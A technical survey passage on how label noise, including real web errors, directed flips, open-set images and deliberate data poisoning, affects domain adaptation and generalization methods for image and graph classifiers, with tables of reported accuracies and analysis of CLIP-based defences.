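Results with random label flips poorly predict the effect of other errors. On Bing-Caltech, where the errors are real, the methods rank differently and their accuracies are much closer together than with random flips. Deliberate errors can lower accuracy far more per image than random flips do. On the Amazon-to-Webcam task, about 80 planted images lowered DANN's accuracy roughly as much as 1,100 random flips.

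### Real errors on Bing-Caltech

The table compares accuracy on Bing-Caltech with accuracy on Office-31 at 40% random label noise. Most of the Bing-Caltech results come from Zhi and colleagues, and those for DANN, CST and DualCAN come from the DualCAN paper by Wang and colleagues. The results for CSR and CPC are for the versions built on CAN.

| Method | Office-31, 40% label noise | Bing-Caltech |
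|---|---|---|
| DANN | 57.3 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 74.4 |
| Self-paced learning | 64.1 | 75.3 |
| MentorNet | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| RTN | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| CAN | 84.3 | 78.0 |
| MDD | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| TCL | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| CST | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| RDA | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| DualCAN | 88.1 | 82.4 |
| CSR | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| CPC | 87.4 | 85.5 |
| UMRDA | 87.1 | 85.8 |

The best and worst methods are 40.6 points apart on Office-31 but only 13.5 on Bing-Caltech, which has real errors. Self-paced learning and MentorNet, both simple loss filters, beat ResNet-50 by 16.6 and 19.7 points after random label flips, but by only 0.9 and 1.2 points on the real errors. On Bing-Caltech, TCL is level with MDD and half a point behind CST, although neither MDD nor CST has a defence against source corruption.

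At least two explanations are plausible. Many of Bing's errors form coherent groups, so a network can learn from a whole cluster of photographs that a crag is a "hawksbill", and those images then have a low loss and pass the filter. The Bing source also has about 470 images per class, so there may be less lost accuracy to recover. These explanations cannot be separated using the published results.

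These results also cannot show how much the errors lowered accuracy, because the Bing source has no clean version. ResNet-50 misclassifies 25.6% of the target images, so the only firm upper limit on the drop is 25.6 points. The real drop must be smaller, because domain shift and difficult classes surely cause some of those mistakes.

A defence's gain on Office-31 also doesn't predict its gain on Bing-Caltech. RDA, which builds on MDD, beats MDD by 11.7 points on Office-31 with randomly flipped labels but by 2.8 on Bing-Caltech. CPC adds 3.1 points to CAN on Office-31 but 7.5 on Bing-Caltech. CAN is weak on Office-Home too, so CPC may be correcting poor clusters as well as the effects of wrong labels. The 0.3-point difference between UMRDA and CPC is too small to rank them, since neither paper gives an error range.

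### Directed flips

Directed flips, also called asymmetric noise, change labels from one class to a specific class that people might confuse with it. *Noise-Aware Generalization* uses hand-picked lists of such pairs. On Office-Home, for example, pencils are labeled as pens, keyboards as laptops and spoons as forks. The flips need not go both ways, and several classes can flip to the same one, as when mice, televisions and computers are all labeled as monitors.

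The stated noise level probably applies only to the classes on the list. In a test on rotated digits, the list covers eight of the ten digits, so flipping 30% of their labels would leave 76% of all labels correct, close to the figure of about 75% in the paper. The Office-Home list covers 27 of 65 classes. If the noise level is defined the same way there, "40% noise" would mean that about 17% of all labels are wrong, assuming the classes are equally common.

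On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, labels from more than 70 classes flip to the same class. If 40% of the labels in each of 70 equally large classes flipped this way, about 98% of the images with that label would be mislabelled. Most images in every class would still have the correct label, which satisfies Ghosh and colleagues' condition for class-dependent flips. But a filter like RDA's, which keeps the same share of images under every label, would keep mostly mislabelled images for this class.

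### Errors that depend on the image

Some images are easier to mislabel than others of the same class. VLCS, the set of four photograph collections that Yu and colleagues used to test DCIC, has many errors of this kind. *Noise-Aware Generalization* counts the noisy images in each collection. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy Yu and colleagues reported for DCIC with each collection as the target and 40% of the source labels flipped.

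| Collection | Images | Noisy images | Share | DCIC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1,415 | 1 | 0.1% | 91.6 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,376 | 479 | 14% | 65.7 |
| SUN | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% | 61.8 |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% | 52.5 |

Most of the noisy images show objects from more than one class but have only one label. A street scene labelled "person" may contain several cars and a tiny figure. In LabelMe, 924 of the 1,238 "person" images are noisy, and according to the paper, many of them resemble the images labelled "car" and "chair".

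DCIC's accuracy falls steadily as the share of noisy images in the target rises. The collections differ in other ways, but noisy test labels may cause part of the drop. For example, a model that predicts "car" for a street full of cars is marked wrong if the label is "person". The source collections in those experiments also contained noisy images (about a third of all VLCS images are noisy by this count), so the 40% of flipped labels came on top of existing errors.

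Image-dependent errors are a problem for any defence that treats all images of a class alike. A noise matrix such as DCIC's gives every photograph of a person the same chance of being labelled "car", whether or not the photograph also shows cars.

### Images that belong to no listed class

Open-set noise consists of source images that belong to none of the classes. Bing-Caltech seems to contain both open-set noise and ordinary label noise. A three-wheeled motorcycle labelled "tricycle" is ordinary label noise, because motorcycles are also a class. A crag labelled "hawksbill" is probably open-set noise, because no class obviously fits it.

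Relabelling cannot correct such an image because every available label is wrong. The only good option is to leave it out or give it little weight. This may partly explain why DualCAN, which relabels source images, beats RDA by 4.5 points on Office-31 but by only 0.7 on Bing-Caltech. CPC avoids most of the problem by training its network on pseudo-labelled target images, so these source images affect it mainly through the class averages.

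*Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation Under Multiple Noisy Environments*, the 2023 journal version of the RDA paper, adds an energy score to detect images from outside the listed classes. Energy is usually calculated from the network's raw class scores sᵢ, before they become probabilities:

energy = −ln Σ exp(sᵢ)

Suppose a network scores two images on three classes. Scores of 8, 1 and 1 give the first image an energy of −8.0, and scores of 2, −5 and −5 give the second an energy of −2.0. The network is more than 99% confident in both cases, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The second image has a higher energy because none of its scores is high, so it may be an outlier.

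The paper reports gains of more than 10% over earlier methods on some transfer tasks. That figure covers its experiments with label, feature and open-set noise together, so it doesn't measure how much open-set noise lowers accuracy or how much of that loss the energy score recovers.

### Deliberately mislabelled images

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) added mislabelled images to an otherwise intact source. They added one for every ten target images, so the poisoned share of the source depends on the sizes of the two domains.

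The table shows DANN's accuracy on Office-31. The added images come from the source domain in one version of the test and from the target domain in the other. The shares are calculated from the standard image counts.

| Task | Added images | Share of the source | Clean | Added from source domain | Added from target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to DSLR | 50 | 1.7% | 84.1 | 79.1 | 59.8 |
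| Amazon to Webcam | 80 | 2.7% | 85.4 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| Webcam to DSLR | 50 | 5.9% | 99.4 | 96.6 | 84.2 |
| DSLR to Webcam | 80 | 13.8% | 96.1 | 95.2 | 76.4 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 282 | 26.2% | 66.8 | 43.4 | 19.8 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 282 | 36.1% | 64.7 | 44.3 | 17.6 |

Mislabelled source images do little harm in small numbers, because the correctly labelled ones outweigh them. When Amazon is the target, they make up a quarter to a third of the source and lower DANN's accuracy by 20 to 23 points. Random flips at a 40% rate lower it by 21 to 26 points on the same two tasks, so choosing the wrong labels deliberately doesn't make much difference by itself.

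Mislabelled target images are far more damaging. In adaptation from Amazon to Webcam, adding 80 of them to the source lowers accuracy by 22.2 points. Randomly flipping about 1,100 Amazon labels (40%) lowers it by 21 to 24 points, depending on which clean result is used as the baseline. The source has no correctly labelled webcam photographs to offset the mislabelled ones. If the network learns the wrong class for a few webcam mugs, alignment can pull the other webcam mugs towards that class too.

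Part of the loss may come directly from the planted images. They make up a tenth of the target, and the test probably includes them, so a network that memorises their labels could lose up to ten points on them alone. That would still leave a loss of about 12 points caused by 80 images.

The other three methods that Mehra and colleagues tested on Office-31 do about as badly. They are CDAN, whose discriminator also uses the predicted classes, and versions of DANN and CDAN that correct for differences in class proportions. With DANN included, the four methods have average accuracies between 82.7% and 87.3% with a clean source and between 53.5% and 59.3% with planted target images.

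On digit images, the attack lowers accuracy from between 67% and 96% to between 0.3% and 12.3% across four methods and four tasks. Random guessing among ten digits would score 10%, so most of these models are consistently wrong, because they have matched each target digit with the wrong source digit. Mehra and colleagues attribute the smaller drops in accuracy on Office-31 to pretraining on ImageNet, which keeps the features from changing quickly.

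Mehra and colleagues also planted mislabelled images that look like ordinary source images, so a visual check of the source may not reveal the attack. In the strongest version of this test, DANN's accuracy from MNIST to the USPS digits fell from 92.2% to 39.3%, while CDAN's fell only from 93.9% to 88.7%. But on MNIST-M, which has MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, the accuracy of both methods was below 7%. In a smaller test with two digits, even correctly labelled planted images could make a model misclassify one chosen target image.

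### Why resistance to random flips gives no guarantee

Mehra and colleagues explain the failures with a lower bound on target error for two classes:

target error ≥ M − source error − distance

The distance is the total difference between the source and target feature distributions, ∫|p_S − p_T|. M measures how often the correct source and target labels disagree for images with the same features. If source mugs and target staplers end up with the same features, for instance, they contribute to M. The bound follows in two steps:

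1. A classifier that labels target images exactly as the source would is wrong wherever the two domains disagree, so its error is M.
2. A trained classifier departs from the source labels on a share of the source images equal to its source error. On the target, that share can be larger by at most the distance. These departures are the only way to avoid mistakes, so they can lower the error by no more than the source error plus the distance.

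Suppose training reaches a source error of 2% and a distance of 0.05. If M is 0.6, at least 53% of the target predictions are wrong. Adaptation methods lower the source error and the distance, and the user can measure both, but measuring M requires target labels that the user doesn't have. A poisoned model can therefore look as if it has adapted well.

M can be large without an attack. Mehra and colleagues construct a simple example in which two solutions fit the source and align the domains equally well, but only one classifies the target correctly. A small amount of false information about target labels is enough to make training favour the wrong solution.

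Random label flips are much easier to overcome, because the errors scatter over many classes and largely cancel. Experiments with random flips also measure the average harm over many possible sets of wrong labels, so they don't measure the damage an attacker could do by choosing one unusually harmful set.

Defences against random label flips might even favour planted images. TCL selects source images partly by how closely they resemble the target, and a planted target image meets that criterion better than a correctly labelled studio shot, though the loss criterion might still reject it. Mehra and colleagues' main tables do not include TCL, RDA or any other defence against source corruption, so how well these defences work against poisoning remains an open question.

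*Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) considers an attacker who controls only the unlabelled target images, so checking the source would not reveal the attack. The attacker cannot access the source model and does not know which adaptation method the user will choose. The attacker tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger. Ordinary target images don't contain the trigger, so the usual accuracy test can miss the backdoor.

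### When the target domain is unseen

In domain generalization, a model trains on several labelled source domains and has no target images, so it cannot use clean ones to correct what it learned from wrong labels. *Noise-Aware Generalization* tests this setting on seven datasets. Three have real errors: VLCS, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and CHAMMI-CP (microscope images of cells). The other four have injected errors: rotated digits, Office-Home, DomainNet and TerraIncognita (wildlife-camera pictures).

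The Office-Home results are useful because the clean and noisy runs come from the same paper. The values are accuracies on the unseen domain with directed flips, averaged over all four choices of that domain. SAGM searches for solutions that change little when the network's weights change slightly, and ERM++ is a carefully tuned version of ordinary training. DL4ND, the paper's own defence, relabels suspect images by comparing them with images from other domains.

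| Training method | Clean | 20% noise | 40% noise | 40% noise with DL4ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.6 | 59.6 | 46.6 | 54.1 |
| SAGM | 69.1 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| ERM++ | 71.7 | 65.8 | 52.3 | 56.4 |

Raising the noise from 0 to 20% lowers accuracy by 5 to 6 points, and raising it from 20% to 40% lowers accuracy by another 12 to 13.5. DL4ND recovers 3.0 to 7.5 of the 17 to 19 points lost at 40% noise.

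At 40% noise, accuracy on new images from the training domains falls by 21 to 23 points, more than it does on unseen domains. The proportional losses are nearly the same, with every method keeping between 71% and 75% of its clean accuracy on both kinds of domain. Under Sanyal and colleagues' theory, memorised errors could do extra harm after a domain shift, but these results show little sign of that.

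With real errors, defences designed for a single domain can lower accuracy. On unseen VLCS collections, ordinary training scores 84.6%, while four defences against label noise (ELR, UNICON, DISC and PLM) score between 82.3% and 84.0%. SAGM, which has no such defence, scores 87.2%, and DL4ND scores 86.8%. On the cell images, where the domains differ less and the labels are noisier, SAGM does worse than ordinary training (41.2% against 42.5%), and DL4ND scores 46.0%.

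V-REx, which penalises uneven performance across the training domains, scores 84.4% on VLCS, about the same as ordinary training. Qiao and Low got a similar result on Office-Home, although their theory suggests that V-REx should help when some labels are wrong.

### Unusual domains can look like label noise

Defences can fail when the data covers several domains, because a correctly labelled image from an unusual domain may look like a mislabelled one. *Noise-Aware Generalization* illustrates this with two images labelled "dog". One is correctly labelled but drawn in an unusual style, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 51%, for a loss of 0.67. The other is mislabelled and gets a probability of 52%, for a loss of 0.65. A filter that removes the image with the higher loss would therefore remove the correctly labelled one.

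For the rotated digits, the paper trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on a limited number of training examples, called support vectors. More than 20% of the support vectors were in the range where distance to the class average could not distinguish a rotated digit from a mislabelled one. Discarding every example in that range would therefore remove many of those that determine the boundary.

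On VLCS, most of the images UNICON selects as clean come from LabelMe, and it treats most SUN images as noise. Yet by the paper's count, 60% of the LabelMe images are noisy, compared with 43% of the SUN images. The filter seems to have kept the collection that was easier to learn, even though it had the most errors.

Filtering each domain separately prevents one collection from dominating, but it can still lower accuracy. Combining SAGM with SWAD, a method that averages network weights during training, gives 87.7% accuracy on unseen VLCS collections. Adding UNICON lowers this to 82.8%, and selecting evenly from every domain raises it only to 86.8%. Using DL4ND instead of UNICON gives 88.6%. Keeping more images from a noisy collection for balance also keeps more of its errors. In a test on the "person" class, the best results came from a small, clean selection drawn mostly from Pascal VOC.

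DL4ND compares each suspect image with images from other domains, where a misleading similarity, such as the same background colour, is less likely to recur. On rotated digits with 30% directed label flips, it raised the share of correct labels to 98.1% and accuracy on unseen rotations from 87.9% to 97.8%. However, the results depend on when relabelling happens. On PACS with SAGM, relabelling after 300 training steps gave 84.9% accuracy, slightly worse than the 85.3% without relabelling, while relabelling after 600 steps gave 88.8%.

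The same confusion could arise in ordinary domain adaptation, even though the source is treated as a single domain. The Art domain of Office-Home mixes sketches, paintings and ornaments, and Bing returns cartoons as well as photographs. A filter could wrongly flag images in the rarer styles as errors. DL4ND could not help directly, because it needs a domain label for each image.

### Proteins and molecules

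Label noise also affects adaptation between sets of graphs, whose nodes and edges can represent the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label Domain Adaptation Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrupt 30% of the source labels. They divide the PROTEINS dataset, where the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins, into four domains by graph density, which gives twelve transfer tasks.

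Noise of 30% is severe when there are only two classes, because it multiplies the difference in error between two classifiers by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 0.587 for 40% uniform flips on Office-31. At 50%, the highest level tested, the labels would carry no information if flips were equally likely in both classes.

Their method, NeGPR, trains two networks on different descriptions of each graph. One network passes information between neighbouring nodes, and the other detects larger patterns such as paths. When a network is at least 90% confident in its prediction for a target graph, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label for training the other network, much as in co-teaching. The averages below are calculated from the results on the twelve tasks.

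| Method | Defence against label noise | Adapts to the target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | No | 48.5 |
| Co-teaching | Yes | No | 49.7 |
| CoCo | No | Yes | 51.4 |
| DEAL | No | Yes | 57.8 |
| ROAD | Yes | Yes | 58.2 |
| ALEX | Yes | Yes | 65.8 |
| NeGPR | Yes | Yes | 68.6 |

As on Office-31, a defence without adaptation achieves little, and the best methods combine defence with adaptation. The noise-specific parts of NeGPR make a modest difference. Removing the loss that keeps predictions consistent between similar source graphs lowers average accuracy by 2.9 points, and removing the term that limits the effect of wrong pseudo-labels lowers it by 2.0. Removing either of the two networks lowers accuracy to about 50%.

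It is hard to tell from these accuracies how much harm label noise does, because the main results include no run with clean labels. Much of the difficulty probably comes from the domain shift. On the task from the first domain to the fourth, five quite different methods score between 23.8% and 25.4%. They may be assigning nearly every protein to a class that is common in the source but rare in the target. Because there are only two classes, reversing all of GCN's answers would score 76.2%, almost as much as NeGPR's 77.1%. On the task from the fourth domain to the first, reversing them would score 77.5%, well above NeGPR's 63.2%.

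On six tasks between separate protein and molecule datasets, NeGPR again scores highest, but on two of them it leads CoCo, which has no defence against wrong labels, by only 0.5 and 0.7 points. The standard deviations over five runs are between 2 and 3 points, so those two results do not show that NeGPR is better than CoCo.

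## Does source corruption still matter when the model has other knowledge to draw on?

Wrong source labels can do the most harm when the model has no other way to link target images to class names. A model such as CLIP has already learned that link from captioned images, and a few labelled target images can also provide it. Either could limit the damage, but no one appears to have measured by how much in unsupervised domain adaptation.

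### The standard models already have outside knowledge

Nearly all published results for corrupted Office-31 and Office-Home come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the models never depended on the source data alone. LapRLS's accuracy under label noise suggests that ImageNet features keep much of their value if wrong labels cannot change them.

ImageNet training gives the model visual features but no classifier for the task's 31 or 65 classes, so the model still has to learn from the source labels which features indicate a mug and which indicate a stapler.

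Researchers keep using ResNet-50 so they can compare new results with old ones. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) still uses it on both datasets, although it adds CLIP as a guide.

### How CLIP classifies an image by name

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers the image's similarity to the other texts in the batch.

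*Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes how CLIP can then classify images without further training, known as zero-shot classification:

1. Insert each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a mug".
2. Turn each phrase into a vector with the text encoder, and the image into a vector with the image encoder.
3. Choose the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector.

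The similarities sₖ also give a probability for each class i:

P(class i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the predicted probabilities. With τ = 0.01 and only two classes, similarities of 0.30 for "mug" and 0.26 for "stapler" give "mug" a probability of 98%. Wrong source labels cannot affect this prediction, because the calculation uses no source data.

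### Results without source labels

The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) lists an average accuracy of 82.4% for zero-shot CLIP on Office-Home. DualCAN, which uses a ResNet-50, reaches 73.7% there with an intact source. Part of CLIP's lead probably comes from its image encoder, the transformer ViT-B/16. AD-CLIP, an adaptation method that uses CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, averages 75.9% with a labelled source.

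Feng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP*, compared CLIP with other transformer-based methods on three Office-Home targets. The other methods learned from correctly labelled Real-World photographs, while CLIP used no source data.

| Method | Pretraining data | Source labels | Art | Clipart | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
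| TVT | ImageNet-1K | Yes | 79.1 | 67.2 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| CDTrans | ImageNet-1K | Yes | 82.0 | 66.0 | 90.6 | 79.5 |
| Broad | Image–text pairs | Yes | 81.7 | 72.5 | 87.2 | 80.5 |
| TVT | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 85.5 | 74.6 | 90.6 | 83.6 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Image–text pairs | No | 82.7 | 68.7 | 89.9 | 80.4 |
| CLIP, self-trained | Image–text pairs | No | 84.7 | 74.1 | 93.4 | 84.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP is slightly behind Broad and 3.2 points behind the better version of TVT, although Feng and colleagues write that all the CLIP results beat the other methods. Self-trained CLIP has the highest average, but TVT is ahead on Art and Clipart. Pretraining data also has a large effect. TVT gains 5.5 points from the larger ImageNet collection, while TVT and CDTrans differ by only 1.4 points when they use the same pretraining data.

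For self-training, CLIP assigns pseudo-labels to the target images and keeps only the confident ones. Both encoders stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small vector added to each class's text vector. In a separate comparison on DomainNet, this approach raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 56.4%, while adjusting all of CLIP's weights lowered it to 40.8%.

CLIP does badly on some kinds of images. On DomainNet's Quickdraw domain of rough line drawings, it scores 13.1% without further training and 17.6% after self-training with the word "quickdraw" added to its prompts. CDTrans scores 16.2% there after learning from labelled photographs, so correct labels from a very different domain don't solve the problem either.

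Source data can also be unnecessary when the target contains unknown classes. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) tests this on Office-Home with a score that combines accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones. Its training-free method scores 74.7 with CLIP's ResNet encoder, compared with 65.4 for a method that starts from a source-trained model. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a "diminishing reliance on source data" across the field, but counts transfer between very different domains as an open problem.

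These results limit how much accuracy a user has to lose when the source is corrupted. If a method reaches 86% with a clean source and CLIP reaches 84% without any source, a user who discards the corrupted source loses two points. A user who trains on it could lose more, because wrong labels can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Without target labels, it is also hard to know which choice is better.

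No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover CLIP or another transformer adapted from a corrupted source on Office-Home, so how much accuracy such models lose there is unknown.

### Using CLIP to find wrong labels

Small-loss selection relies on a network that is learning from the wrong labels itself. Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2024), in *CLIPCleaner*, use zero-shot CLIP instead, whose judgement doesn't depend on those labels. A language model adds typical features to the phrases, such as an animal's colour or habitat. CLIPCleaner then selects images by one of two rules:

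- Divide the probability of the given label by that of CLIP's favourite class, and keep the image if the ratio reaches a threshold, usually 1.
- Calculate each image's loss from CLIP's probabilities, split the losses of each class into a low and a high group, and keep the low group.

Knowledge from outside the source data can help with errors that form coherent groups. In WebVision, a collection of web images, small-loss selection accepted many wrong images for "tench", a fish, because they resembled real tench in colour or texture. CLIPCleaner rejected them. It might also reject the images of crags that Bing returned for "hawksbill", a turtle, but CLIP learned from web text too and could associate the word with both the turtle and the crags. A phrase that mentions a shell would make the intended meaning clearer.

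With a threshold of 1, the first rule keeps an image only if its label matches CLIP's top prediction. Suppose CLIP classifies 82% of the source images correctly and its errors are spread evenly over 64 wrong classes. If 40% of labels flip uniformly, the rule keeps 82% of the correct labels and 0.3% of the wrong ones, so only about 0.2% of the selected labels are wrong. If the flips instead always go to the class that CLIP confuses with the true one, about 13% of the selected labels are wrong. The rule also discards correct labels when CLIP misclassifies the image. On Clipart, where zero-shot CLIP scores 67.8%, it would discard about a third of the correct labels.

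The selected labels therefore cannot correct CLIP's mistakes on the source. If CLIP is good enough to check the source, it may also be good enough to classify the target directly. The filter is more useful for training a smaller final network, an advantage that Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras also point out.

DEFT, from Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, adapts CLIP to the noisy data before using it as a filter. It works in two stages:

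1. Learn a positive and a negative text prompt for each class, while adjusting a small number of parameters in the image encoder. Keep an image if it is more similar to the positive prompt for its label than to the negative one.
2. Train a full image network on the selected images.

The negative prompt acts as a separate threshold for each image, so DEFT doesn't require the noise rate as an input. DEFT learns to recognize wrong labels by pairing each training image with a different, randomly chosen class.

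The two stages follow from an experiment on fine-tuning CLIP. On Tiny-ImageNet with wrong labels, adjusting all the weights damaged the pretrained features, and accuracy fell sharply as the noise increased. Adjusting only a few parameters worked better under heavy noise, especially with a classifier based on text prompts. With clean labels, adjusting all the weights worked best, and on detailed classification tasks, such as telling car models apart, it was 2.8% more accurate on average than adjusting a few parameters.

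CLIPCleaner and DEFT were designed for ordinary classification, where training and test images come from the same domain, so their results do not show how much such a filter would raise accuracy on a different target domain.

### Class names as anchors

*A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* combines CLIP's text encoder with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. As in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, the model trains on several noisy domains and has no target images to adapt to. The method, A³W, works as follows:

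1. CLIP turns "a photo of a" plus each class name into a fixed vector, the anchor for that class.
2. The ResNet-50 trains normally for the first 10% of the steps.
3. A separate layer for each class then maps image features into the same space as the anchors. Training moves each image towards the anchor of its given label.
4. Images closer to their anchor count for more, both in this alignment and in the classification loss.

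The weight of image i in a batch is:

wᵢ = exp(τ × cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ × cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the mapped image and its anchor. Of the settings tested, τ = 10 worked best. With that value, an image with a similarity of 0.8 counts 20 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5. A mug labelled "stapler" should count for little because it is far from the "stapler" anchor, unless the network has memorised the wrong label and mapped the image close to that anchor.

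The table shows accuracy on unseen domains with 10% and 25% uniform label noise. SVIRO contains synthetic pictures of car interiors, and the DomainNet test uses only 15 of the 345 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, 10% | A³W, 10% | Ordinary training, 25% | A³W, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.0 | 85.2 | 74.5 | 82.1 |
| VLCS | 75.0 | 78.5 | 71.9 | 76.1 |
| Office-Home | 62.2 | 68.2 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
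| SVIRO | 80.8 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 93.9 |
| DomainNet | 70.8 | 76.1 | 65.0 | 73.9 |

A³W loses less accuracy than ordinary training on all five datasets when the noise rises from 10% to 25%. On Office-Home, it loses 3.0 points, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training.

The anchors explain little of this advantage. Removing them lowers accuracy on Office-Home by only 0.1 points, and giving all images equal weight lowers it by 0.5, while A³W leads ordinary training by 10.3. Some of the remaining lead may come from averaging the network's weights over the course of training, which the paper does not test separately. Differences in experimental set-up may also contribute, because most of the baseline results come from Qiao and Low's paper.

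Anchors matter most on SVIRO, where removing them lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. Its class names, such as "child in convertible car seat", are unusually descriptive, so they may give the model more useful information than single words do.

The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic for an unseen domain, because the experiments use 20% of the labelled target data to choose settings. The DomainNet results are inconsistent, with A³W scoring 73.9% in the main results but 86.5% in the test that removes its components.

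### Errors in the pretraining data

Pretraining data contains errors too, and they can lower target accuracy even when the source labels are correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* by adding errors to the data before pretraining a ResNet-50. They flipped labels uniformly in ImageNet and swapped captions between images in YFCC15M, a collection of captioned images on which they trained the network the same way as CLIP. They used noise rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

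They then froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on new tasks. In the 14 "in-domain" tasks, they trained and tested the classifier on images from the same dataset, though not from the pretraining data. In the "out-of-domain" tasks, they trained it on one domain, such as DomainNet's photographs or sketches, and tested it on others. These tasks resemble ResNet-50's source-only transfer on Office-31 with clean source labels.

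In-domain accuracy rose slightly with 5% or 10% pretraining noise and fell at higher rates. Out-of-domain accuracy fell at every noise rate from 5% up. Testing on images from the same domain could therefore make a little noise look harmless or even helpful.

Chen and colleagues link both effects to how the features vary. They break the features down into independent directions and measure the strength of each one by its singular value σᵢ. One of their measures is:

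−ln(σ₁ / Σ σᵢ)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, so the measure rises when the strongest direction accounts for a smaller share of the total. For example, it rises from 0.51 to 0.92 if singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 become 4, 2, 2 and 2. More pretraining noise raised this measure, and higher values went with lower out-of-domain accuracy. The proposed explanation is that the network uses more directions to fit the errors. A small increase can provide useful variety within a domain, but it weakens the strongest direction, which matters most for transfer. The evidence is correlational and does not prove this mechanism.

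NMTune, a remedy for errors in pretraining data, leaves the pretrained network unchanged and adds a small network that transforms its features. Training keeps the new features close to the old ones, reduces overlap among the new features and strengthens their largest singular value. On five large vision models pretrained on noisy data, NMTune raised out-of-domain accuracy by 1.5 to 3.6 points over a linear classifier. Adding the network without these three constraints accounts for 0.3 to 2.6 points of that gain. These models have no counterparts pretrained on clean data, so the gains do not measure how much the errors had lowered accuracy.

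In an extended study, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a ViT-B/16, another captioned dataset, other kinds of noise and other ways of adapting the model. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the finding as a general rule that pretraining noise always hurts out-of-domain accuracy, and that more than 10% noise also hurts in-domain accuracy. The rule is based on artificial errors, such as flips and caption swaps, and may not hold for real web errors.

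A few experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with errors in both the pretraining labels and the later training labels gave similar results. They did not include a shift to another domain.

### Random numbers as a source domain

Source data made of random numbers can still improve target accuracy if some target examples have labels. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise May Contain Transferable Knowledge*, found this in about 330 tasks where the source and target have different kinds of features, such as text and images. The target had three or five labelled examples per class, depending on the dataset, and many unlabelled ones.

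The researchers first renumbered the source classes, so that every example of class 1 might become class 5, while the target labels stayed correct. Accuracy hardly changed. They then replaced the source data with random vectors, drawing each class from a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre. Accuracy was again about the same as with real source data.

The random source works because it provides well-separated clusters. Each method uses separate networks to map source and target inputs into a shared space. The labelled target examples determine which class each cluster represents, and alignment then moves the unlabelled examples towards those clusters. If cluster 5 represents mugs in the target, it doesn't matter whether its source examples are staplers or random numbers.

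Changing class numbers in this way is very different from ordinary label noise, because all the staplers still share one label and the source classes remain separate. If 40% of the stapler labels flipped at random, staplers would have conflicting labels.

DANN and MDD also use one feature extractor for both domains, so they cannot treat a source stapler and a target stapler differently. Yao and colleagues tested a model with a shared network on source and target examples from the same dataset, with 1% of the target examples labelled. When the source classes were numbered wrongly, the model did extremely poorly, much worse than without the source data.

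*Semi-Supervised Noise Adaptation* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, applies the idea to standard image datasets. Its method, NAF, generates 50 random vectors of 1,024 numbers for each class. It trains a classifier on these vectors and the labelled target images, and aligns all the target images with the clusters of random vectors. With a ResNet-18 and four labelled images per class, NAF raises accuracy from 55.6% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.4% to 49.0% on CIFAR-100.

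The benefit depends on the target labels. The following results come from another set of runs on CIFAR-100:

| Labelled target images per class | Without the random source | With the random source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 54.1 | 59.5 |
| 20 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

With no target labels, accuracy is close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, because nothing connects a random cluster with a kind of image. In unsupervised domain adaptation with a ResNet-50, the source labels have to provide that connection, so these results do not show that wrong source labels are harmless.

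The random source also has to keep its classes separate. When NAF used the same random vector for every class, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class fell to 6.8%. This is clear negative transfer, because accuracy was 42.2% without any source.

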